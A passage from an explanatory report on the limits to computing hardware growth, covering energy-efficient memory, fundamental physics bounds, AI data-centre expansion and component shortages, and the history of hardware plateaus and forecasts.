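where R is the resistance of the path and t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss tenfold. The supply can then draw the stored charge back out just as slowly and use it again.

Running chips more slowly means buying more of them to do the same work. In Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100, hardware costs ten times as much as electricity. A reversible version running at a tenth of the speed would need ten times as many chips, so hardware costs would rise from 10 units to 100 while electricity costs fell from 1 unit to 0.1. Running slower makes sense only if chips become far cheaper than the electricity they use, or if no more electricity is available at any price. Leakage sets another limit, because a transistor that takes longer over each operation leaks current for longer.

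Superconducting circuits have no resistance to steady currents. Researchers have used them to move bits along a register, a much simpler device than a processor, with less than kT ln 2 of energy per step. This doesn't break Landauer's rule, because moving a bit doesn't erase it.

Computing with light is another way to get below the Landauer limit. Tye and colleagues describe a proposed optical neural network that would need 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a multiplication and addition, about a sixtieth of the limit for the same step in digital logic. But producing the network's weights electrically would take at least 10⁻¹⁵ joules, 20,000 times as much.

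### A superconducting memory bit

A memory described in October 2026 comes close to the Landauer limit at a very low temperature. A magnetic field can enter a thin superconducting film as vortices, tiny whirlpools of current that each carry a fixed amount of magnetic flux. Defects in the film hold a vortex in place. Where two defects lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex can sit at either one, and its position stores a bit.

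In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026), Fridman, Keren and colleagues used an alternating current to push single vortices back and forth in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin (−269°C). A magnetic sensor on a fine tip tracked each vortex to within about 0.3 nanometres. They calculated the work from how far the vortex's motion lagged behind the force. At the most efficient pair of sites, a full cycle required work of about four times the Landauer limit for that temperature.

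The steady push leaves the vortex in a known position before every move, so a cycle is not an erasure. The researchers therefore simulated an erasure from a random starting state and found that it used about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations a second. They expect about ten times the limit at 250 million a second. Their slowest cycles used less energy than the limit, but at that pace the vortex hopped between the sites at random and stored no information.

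As on a hard disk, using less energy here means storing data for less time. At the most efficient pair of sites, heat alone moved the vortex about 7,000 times a second, so a stored bit would last about a seventh of a millisecond. The team estimated from its model that the vortex would stay in place for about eleven days at another pair of sites, but moving it between those sites took more energy.

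Refrigeration cancels most of the advantage. At 4.2 kelvin, five times the Landauer limit is 2 × 10⁻²² joules. An ideal refrigerator that releases heat at room temperature needs about 70 joules of work for every joule it removes at 4.2 kelvin. This brings the total to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is exactly five times the limit at room temperature, so even ideal refrigeration cancels all of the saving from the lower Landauer limit. Real refrigerators need roughly 250 to 1,000 joules of work per joule removed, which brings the total to 0.5 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The CMOS model's midpoint for switching a transistor at room temperature is within that range.

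The memory would still use less energy than today's chips. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the memory's claimed million-fold advantage. With a real refrigerator, the advantage falls to between 1,000-fold and 4,000-fold. That estimate excludes the circuits needed to read and control the vortices, and the heat their wires would carry into the cold chamber.

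### Limits on speed and storage from fundamental physics

Physics limits how fast any system can compute, even one that wastes no energy. A system with energy E above its lowest possible state can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer, counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), and got a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A Rubin chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, so even if each one counts as several hundred elementary steps, the limit is more than 30 orders of magnitude higher.

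A computer could approach Lloyd's limit only by turning all of its matter into energy and keeping control of that energy, and the computer would then be as hot as a nuclear explosion. In a real chip, nearly all of the energy is in the mass of atomic nuclei and does no computing. Applying Lloyd's formula only to the energy that one electron gains from a 0.7-volt supply gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ steps per second, which is still about 300,000 times the clock speed of an AI chip. Clock speeds stopped rising because of overheating long before they came near that rate.

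The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a similar limit for storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

bits = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Trying to pack in more information would require so much energy that the sphere would collapse into a black hole. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The memory attached to a Rubin chip holds 2.3 × 10¹² bits, about 10³⁰ times fewer, and its makers are already struggling to fit taller capacitors into each cell.

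## Building more chips when each chip improves slowly

Demand for AI computing is growing faster than chips are improving, so companies buy more chips. The standard unit for comparing their total capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The largest AI data centre grew from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 1.5 million in November 2026, about nineteen times as many, while transistor density was rising by only 11 to 18 per cent a year. Buying more chips also has limits, and by late 2026 AI companies were short of several parts they needed.

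### How compute outran density

Epoch AI tracks the largest single site by computing capacity. The table lists some of the record holders and the two largest increases planned by early 2028.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | 470,000 |
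| November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |
| November 2027 (planned) | QTS, Cedar Rapids | 3,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. Over roughly the same period, the record for power capacity at one site doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 per cent of the growth in computing therefore came from using more power, and the rest from chips that do more per watt. Increases in transistor density, at their recent rate, would account for about a tenth of the growth.

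Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as the largest site by power, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

These plans imply slower growth than the recent trend. Going from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 3.7 million by January 2028 means doubling about every eleven months. A company could still announce something larger, but it would have little time to build it by then.

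Manufacturers are also putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia's Rubin has two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory, and TSMC predicts that the number of computing transistors per package will rise 48-fold between 2024 and 2029, according to press coverage quoted by Parekh in *AI*. If density rises 10 per cent a year, it will contribute a factor of 1.6 over those five years, and the remaining factor of 30 will have to come from more silicon. Larger packages let chips communicate faster, but they do not relieve a shortage of wafers, because 30 times the silicon needs 30 times the wafer area.

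### Spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy much of this hardware. Their combined capital spending, which includes warehouses and ordinary servers as well as AI, passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The companies also raised their spending plans for the whole year.

| Company | 2026 plan in January ($ billion) | 2026 plan in October ($ billion) |
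|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown about 1.7× a year. That matches the rough estimate from dividing growth in computing power sold by growth in price-performance.

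The companies are running out of spare cash to pay for this. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter every company except Microsoft had negative free cash flow. They can still borrow. In a study of Anthropic's expansion listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But spending can't grow at this rate for long. If it kept growing 1.7× a year, the four companies would spend about $6 trillion in 2030, around 4 per cent of likely world output.

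### What limited chip production in 2025

An AI chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to join them. A shortage of any one holds back the finished product:

chips made = the smallest of (dies available / dies per chip, memory available / memory per chip, packaging available / packaging per chip)

The production stage with the least capacity limits chip output, so expanding any other stage adds nothing. To find that stage, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of packaging, HBM and the most advanced logic wafers went to the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, in 2025. It worked out chip volumes mostly from company revenues, then calculated the parts those chips required, allowing for factories making the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging them about 8 weeks before. The four designers used over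 90 per cent of the packaging and HBM but only about 12 per cent of the wafers.

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main bottlenecks. AI companies had 12 per cent of the wafers and could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. But they had almost nobody left to outbid for packaging and HBM, so they had to wait for new capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. This is better evidence of a shortage than AI companies' high share of supply. Manufacturers make HBM almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would buy nearly all of it even if it were plentiful.

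### Wafers and lithography machines

About 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers were available for chips shipped in 2025. AI companies have since moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and AI's share of that process rose from 5 per cent in 2025 to 36 per cent in 2026, according to TrendForce figures cited by Live in the Future. Part of the increase comes from designers leaving the older 5-nanometre family, but the higher share still leaves AI companies much less room to grow by outbidding other buyers. AI could in principle have increased its 3-nanometre wafer supply twentyfold from a 5 per cent share, but it can increase it less than threefold from 36 per cent.

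Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that TSMC raised 3-nanometre output to as many as 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026 but still could not meet AI demand. Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, told customers the company had no wafers to spare and blamed the makers of chipmaking tools, whose chief executives were in the room.

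The supply of chipmaking tools grows slowly. ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, delivered about 50 of them in 2025, and Epoch AI puts the wait for ASML's equipment at 12 to 18 months. Because of that wait, today's shortage also depends on how many tools TSMC ordered a year or two ago.

### Advanced packaging

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, rose nearly fivefold, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. That eased the shortage for a time, but it had returned by September 2026, when *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both packaging and wafers were in short supply.

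Larger packages use up some of the new capacity. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, was widely rumoured to have four processor dies, but the company chose two. Live in the Future reports that four dies would have needed a package 7.5 to 8 times the area that a lithography machine exposes at once. At eight times, each package would cover about 6,900 square millimetres, and a wafer would fit at most ten, even ignoring the space lost at its round edge.

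Packaging capacity can expand faster than wafer capacity because the tools arrive sooner. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the wait for packaging equipment at eight months, longer than before.

### Memory and the other people who buy it

The HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Over the same two years, the four chip designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of component costs. Chips also hold more HBM than before. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. Epoch AI expects memory supply to stay tight through 2027.

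AI's demand for HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory because both are made from DRAM wafers. According to Micron, HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same number of bits, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes that could have gone into phones and computers. Device makers must compete for the remaining supply, which raises its price. They can't design around the shortage because every phone and computer needs DRAM.

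### Electricity and construction

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Getting enough power to one site quickly is difficult. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that gas turbine orders are backlogged into the early 2030s and that transmission lines take about a decade to build. The utility AEP paused new data-centre connections in Ohio. Meta responded to such delays with an on-site gas plant, which avoids the wait for a grid connection but still requires turbines.

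AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than most customers can. An H100 cost about ten times as much as the electricity it would use in five years, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 9 per cent. They can therefore use generators that other buyers would consider too expensive. Epoch AI takes this view in a December 2025 newsletter, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

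A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. Construction delays hold up some companies. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft spent less than analysts predicted in the third quarter of 2026, partly because other firms were late in delivering capacity it had arranged to use. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

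In late 2026, memory and advanced wafers look like the tightest limits on AI computing as a whole. Their makers have sold all they can produce, and they take longer to add capacity than TSMC takes to add packaging. Shortages of smaller parts can also hold up production. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, was also short of optical components and circuit boards. Output is still rising fast. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter, 65 per cent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

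### Raw and refined materials

A material can be plentiful in the ground but still in short supply because only a few companies refine it, a government restricts exports, or new plants take years to build. All three problems affect AI hardware more than geological scarcity does. The output figures below are approximate and mostly for 2024.

| Material | World output per year | Use in AI hardware | Main supply risk |
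|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 million tonnes refined | Wiring, transformers, cooling | New mines take many years |
| Gallium | 760 tonnes | Power converters, some lasers | China produces about 99 per cent |
| Germanium | 200 tonnes | Optical fibre | China refines most of it |
| Helium | 180 million cubic metres | Cooling wafers during manufacture | The US and Qatar produce most of it |
| High-purity quartz | – | Crucibles for melting silicon | Most comes from one town in North Carolina |
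| Low-expansion glass cloth | – | The base under a chip package | One Japanese company makes most of it |

A large data centre contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Building another 30 gigawatts, the total capacity of AI data centres at the end of 2025, would take about 800,000 tonnes, or 3 per cent of a year's refined output. That is enough to affect the price but not to stop construction. Known reserves of nearly a billion tonnes would last about forty years at the current rate of mining, and they tend to grow as companies explore. But a new mine often takes more than fifteen years to go from discovery to production.

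**Gallium and germanium.** AI needs very little gallium. A layer of gallium nitride 5 micrometres thick on a 200-millimetre wafer contains about 0.8 grams, so even if the process wasted three-quarters of the metal, one tonne would coat about 300,000 wafers. Gallium is also plentiful. The bauxite mined each year for aluminium contains roughly thirty times as much gallium as the world produces, but few refineries outside China extract it. Germanium demand is more closely tied to AI's growth, because optical fibre takes around a third of the small world supply and data centres use a great deal of fibre. China required export licences for both metals from August 2023 and banned sales to the US in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

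**Helium.** Chipmakers use perhaps a fifth of the world's helium, and AI chips alone probably use no more than a few per cent of it. Known resources would last about two centuries at today's rate of use. But helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar ships about a third of the world's output through the Strait of Hormuz. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the strait could slow data-centre expansion but probably would not derail it.

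Two companies mine most of the world's purest quartz at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. This quartz is used to make the crucibles in which silicon is melted. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks, and chipmakers had stocks to draw on. AI uses a tiny fraction of this quartz, because solar panel makers melt far more silicon than the whole chip industry does.

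**Glass cloth** is the one material on the list that clearly limits AI chips now. The base of a chip package contains woven glass that must expand very little when heated, or the package warps and its connections crack. Nittobo makes most of this cloth, and by early 2026 phone makers such as Apple were competing with AI companies for it. The ingredients are common, but furnaces and the skill to spin flawless fibre are scarce, and Nittobo's main expansion was not due until 2027.

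### A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030

Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. That growth would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. It estimated the largest run each of four constraints would permit.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
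| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits the size of a training run because training proceeds in steps, and no step can finish until signals have passed through the whole model and back. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improves the model little. A larger run therefore needs more steps, and only a limited number fit into a few months.

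Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that took 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, number formats with fewer bits to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

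Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, but did not predict that anyone would pay for one. It expected power to be the first constraint and chip production the second.

Training compute has roughly kept to this path. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier, or almost exactly 4× growth a year. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, when a run on trend would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers publish less about their models than they used to, so the gap may reflect undisclosed runs.

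The hardware needed for 2030 now looks attainable. Running for nine months at 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, 11 million H100-equivalents would perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Hyperion would supply about a third of that in early 2028. A nine-month run has to start by about March 2030 to finish by the end of the year, so the largest site would be big enough in time even if the size of the largest site doubled only every fourteen months from now. A developer could also combine several sites.

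At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, 11 million H100-equivalents would need about 7 gigawatts for the chips and servers, or perhaps 3 gigawatts after three more years of efficiency gains. Epoch AI put the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, the hardware and buildings for 11 million H100-equivalents would cost $550 billion. If price-performance kept improving by 49 per cent a year for three years, the cost would fall to about $170 billion, which is less than Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. However, buildings and power plants will not get cheaper as fast as chips.

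Epoch AI's projection of about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in the US by 2030 was too low. The world had that much by the end of 2025, and most of the large sites Epoch tracks are American. Epoch has also been wrong so far about which constraint would come first, since packaging, memory and wafers held back growth before electricity did. Electricity could become the tighter limit by 2030, when a single training run would need several times the power of any site operating now.

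### Lead times

According to a later Epoch AI essay, larger investments in compute take longer to produce a working model, which is a reason to expect slower growth even if large runs remain possible.

| Main task | Compute investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
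| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times today's sums at once, because the returns are uncertain. If they instead increase spending in steps and wait to see what each step earns, longer lead times slow growth. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At a constant rate, that stock would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected delays to push this back to around 2035.

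The essay also gives reasons why the effect might be smaller. SpaceXAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a large site can open one building at a time. Better forecasts of a model's economic value would let investors commit before the previous model has paid off.

Investors have been less patient than the argument assumed. By the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and spending on compute was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. These companies are ordering the next stage long before they know what the current one will earn. The argument has been more accurate about physical limits. TSMC can't meet demand in 2026 because new tools and factories take years to deliver and build, and large orders placed now will not relieve the shortage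 before 2028.

### The heat a planet can get rid of

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that the need to shed this heat will be the main limit on AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. It distinguishes fossil and nuclear fuels, which release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, from solar and wind power, which mostly redirect energy that the Earth was already absorbing.

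They give no figures for how close the limit is, but the comparison is simple:

| | Power (gigawatts) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, end of 2025 | 30 | – |
| All human energy use | about 20,000 | 0.15% |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | about 120,000,000 | 0.000025% |

The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so to radiate 1 per cent more heat it must get about a quarter of 1 per cent hotter. For the Earth, which averages 288 kelvin, that is a rise of 0.7°C, and feedbacks such as melting ice would add to it. Added heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would therefore be a serious climate problem. It would take 1.2 million gigawatts, about 40,000 times AI's present capacity.

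If AI's power use doubled every year, it would match today's human energy use in a little over nine years and reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about fifteen. Cost would limit this growth first. At New Carlisle's roughly $32 billion per gigawatt, matching human energy use would cost more than five years of world economic output, and reaching 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would cost over 300 years of it. For now, the carbon dioxide from gas-fired power plants is a much larger concern than their heat, because over its time in the atmosphere it traps many times more energy than burning the gas released.

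Zhu and Zhu suggest moving data centres into orbit to keep their heat off the planet. Without air or water to carry the heat away, the data centres would have to radiate all of it. A flat panel at 45°C, the temperature of Rubin's coolant, radiates about 1,160 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need nearly a square kilometre of panels, and more if sunlight fell on them.

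## What the plateaus have in common and how forecasts of them fared

AI companies have kept computing power growing by buying more chips as density growth slowed. Users of other hardware had already made similar adjustments. Progress slowed for years in six of the eight components compared below. Forecasters made mistakes in both directions. Engineers got past limits that experts had called final, and trends ended soon after experts had predicted they would continue for another decade.

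### Eight components compared

Growth rates in the table are per year. The earlier rate for optical discs is for capacity per layer from 1982, the year the technology was introduced according to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). The earlier rate for SRAM assumes two years per generation and is based on *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond* (Iwai, 2009), which reported that each generation of test cells took up between half and two-thirds of the area of the one before.

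| Quantity | Limit met | Growth before | Growth after | Slow years | What restarted growth | Did the service keep growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk density | Heat flips small grains | 40% | 2% | Early 2010s to 2024 | Writing with heat | Yes, after a pause |
| Optical disc capacity | Diffraction | 16% | Near 0 | Since 2006 | Nothing | Yes, through streaming and tape |
| Processor clock speed | Heat | 40% | 2.5% | Since 2004 | Nothing | Yes, for work that many cores can share |
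| DRAM density | Charge needed per cell | 59% | 7% | Since about 2014 | Nothing yet | Bandwidth grew, at a higher price per gigabyte |
| SRAM density | Mismatch between tiny transistors | 22–41% | 2–3% | Since 2020 | Perhaps a new TSMC process in 2028 | Only by using more chip area |
| Logic density | Leakage, wiring and cost | 41% | 11–18% | Since the mid-2010s | Nothing yet | Yes, with more and larger chips |
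| Flash density | Electrons per cell | 33% | 31% | None | Stacking, before growth slowed | Yes |
| Tape density | None yet | 21% | 19% | None | – | Yes |

### Patterns and exceptions

Growth often slowed well before the component reached a hard physical limit. Transistor gates are still about three times the length at which tunnelling would make them useless, and tape in the laboratory is sixteen times as dense as tape on sale.

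Clock speed is an exception, because it rose by 40 per cent a year until overheating abruptly stopped the growth. The approaching limit could be seen in chips' power consumption, though not in their speed. According to Iwai, the power consumption of a processor chip rose about 100,000-fold between 1970 and 2000, while ideal scaling would have required no increase for a chip of constant size. Similarly, hard disk density grew fastest in the fifteen years before 2005, while the number of grains in each bit was running down. Fast growth is therefore poor evidence that a limit is far away. It is more useful to ask what the growth is using up and how much of that is left.

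New technologies that worked in the laboratory usually took more than a decade to reach the market. Heat-assisted recording took Seagate about 25 years. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography went onto industry roadmaps in 2001, and IRDS (2020), the current roadmap group, reported that chipmakers were "finally" using it in volume. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) dates the first papers on the FinFET to the late 1990s, and the design became dominant in the 2010s. Processors with several cores arrived much faster, soon after Intel gave up on a 4 GHz chip. They required a different arrangement of transistors that factories could already make, but no new material or machine.

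When shrinking became difficult, manufacturers added layers or units instead, which made flash much cheaper per bit but did little for optical discs.

Weak demand can also end progress early. Film discs lost their mass audience to streaming before anyone needed a denser disc. *Moore's Law Turns 50* (Chen, 2015), an article by an analyst at the market research firm Trendfocus, describes a milder case. As sales of disks for personal computers shrank, disk makers cut development budgets and staff and moved the remaining money to fewer, safer projects. At the time, heat-assisted recording still needed years of work. But strong demand does not guarantee progress. Every phone and computer needs DRAM, yet its density grew by only 7 per cent a year.

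### Lithography limits that engineers got past

Experts have been predicting the end of optical lithography, the printing of chips with visible or ultraviolet light, since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why they kept being wrong. The early forecasts used two standard formulas:

finest line = k₁ × wavelength / NA

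depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / NA²

NA is the numerical aperture of the lens, and depth of focus is how far the wafer can sit from the ideal position before the image blurs. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the width of the finest line. Setting the second expression equal to three times the first gives NA = k₂ / (3k₁). With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.5, the largest usable aperture was about 0.17. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be 240 nanometres, so the finest possible line was about 1.4 micrometres.

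The formulas were correct, but the numbers experts put into them changed. Machines in the 1970s used mirrors, which are hard to build with a larger aperture. Nikon and Canon entered the market with much better glass lenses. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the line width, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better light-sensitive coatings and process control cut k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture of 0.5 and a k₁ of 0.5, the same wavelength prints lines of 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the supposed limit.

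Henderson concludes that engineers had mistaken what lenses, coatings and customers could do at the time for fixed properties of the technology. The mistake was expensive, with IBM alone spending over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, the intended replacement for optical lithography.

Later forecasts fared similarly. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, saw no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 micrometres, but admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level". The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a plan written by more than 800 experts, warned of a "Red Brick Wall". Levinson (2002), of the chipmaker AMD, expected the 45-nanometre generation to need a new kind of lithography unless some invention changed how engineers used light.

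| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Industry experts: nothing finer than 1.4 micrometres | Passed in the 1980s |
| 1994 | Industry experts: nothing finer than about 0.2 micrometres | 0.13 micrometres by 2001 |
| 1995 | Moore: nothing finer than 0.18 micrometres with conventional optics | 0.13 micrometres by 2001 |
| 2001 | ITRS: unsolved problems could stop scaling as early as 2003 | 45-nanometre generation on sale in 2007 |
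| 2002 | Levinson: a successor for the 45-nanometre generation, barring an invention | Ultraviolet light printed that generation and several later ones |

Levinson's condition matters because engineers did come up with the inventions. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture above 1. They also distorted the mask on purpose so that the blurred image came out right, and exposed the same layer more than once. Markov (2014), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, notes in his review *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that manufacturers eventually used 193-nanometre light for the 14-nanometre generation.

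The diffraction limit itself held. At that wavelength and a numerical aperture of 1.4, a single exposure cannot print a regular pattern of lines finer than about 34 nanometres. Chipmakers printed finer patterns only by using several exposures, which cost more.

The "Red Brick Wall" was also more a list of research needs than a prediction. The ITRS coloured a target red when nobody knew how to manufacture it. The experts expected the industry to reach some red targets eventually, and thought it would never reach others or would make them irrelevant. Research then solved many of the manufacturing problems.

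### Trends that forecasters extended too far

The same roadmap was too optimistic about other things. It projected gates 9 nanometres long in 2016, but gates on leading chips are still around 15. This may be because, according to the document, its main targets were based partly on the business case for keeping up the historical pace, to offset the caution of the specialists in each field. Iwai reports that the 2008 edition delayed its gate-length targets by three years in the near term and five in the longer term because even the most advanced companies could not keep up. Veedrac's estimate of density in 2028 relied on a later roadmap and was also too high.

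Extrapolating the past trend gave even worse forecasts for clock speed. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Intel's chief technology officer predicted in 2002 that processors would run at 30 GHz by 2010. That figure follows from a starting speed of about 2 GHz and the past trend of 40 per cent growth a year, which multiplies speed by about fifteen over eight years. The industry roadmap's forecast of 10 GHz also failed.

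Engineers had known for decades about the leakage that stalled clock speeds. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, traces this knowledge to Dennard's 1974 paper, which noted that leakage below the switching voltage would not scale down with the transistor. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues expected leakage to remain manageable until 2004. Clock speeds stalled that year, though 2004 was also the last year their guidelines covered. Nobody could tell in advance whether someone would find a way around the problem.

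Inside knowledge can make a forecast worse. In 1975 Moore calculated that growth in components per chip would slow, but he expected the old pace to last another five years because Intel was about to launch much larger charge-coupled memories. Engineers then discovered that stray particles from the packaging could erase the stored charge. The memories never became products, and growth slowed immediately. Moore later said the calculation alone would have given a better forecast.

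A forecast can also be roughly right for a poor reason. In *Forecasting the future of data storage*, Daim, Ploykitikoon and colleagues (2008) fitted an S-shaped growth curve to disk density and found that improvement would nearly stop by 2013. Density stayed level in the two years to 2013, but their curve described the older recording method, in which bits lie flat in the disk, and manufacturers were already replacing that method.

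### Loose and tight limits

Markov calls a limit tight if engineers can nearly reach it and loose if it is far above anything achievable. Only tight limits constrain what engineers build.

The ultimate limits of physics are loose. Markov cites two calculations of this kind, which gave Moore's law another 150 and 600 years, while the industry's own roadmap gave it 10 to 20. Such long periods come from a simple formula:

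years until the limit = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

Lloyd's limit on the speed of a one-kilogram computer is more than 30 orders of magnitude above the speed of a current AI chip. Closing that gap would take about 100 doublings, or 200 years at one doubling every two years, but this calculation assumes that the doublings continue. The gap would be just as large if speed stopped rising tomorrow. A distant limit therefore shows only that the laws of physics allow further progress, and the next decade depends on devices, factories and budgets. Even the roadmap's 10 to 20 years looks optimistic, since Intel's transistor density has grown by only 14 per cent a year since 2014.

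One of the few reasonably tight limits in Markov's review concerns parallel computing. Suppose processors cover a flat surface and a signal crosses a fixed distance in each step. After t steps, at most about t² processors are close enough to have affected the result, and each has done at most t operations. The total work is then at most about t³, so a task of T operations takes at least about T^(1/3) steps, however many processors there are. In three dimensions the bound is T^(1/4). A trillion operations would therefore take at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Better transistors don't change these bounds, which depend only on space and the speed of signals.

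Device limits can be tight too, but only while their assumptions hold. The 34-nanometre limit in lithography, for example, is tight for a single exposure but does not apply when two exposures are used. To judge how firm such a limit is, a forecaster has to list its assumptions and estimate the cost of changing each one.

### Whether the cases apply to AI compute

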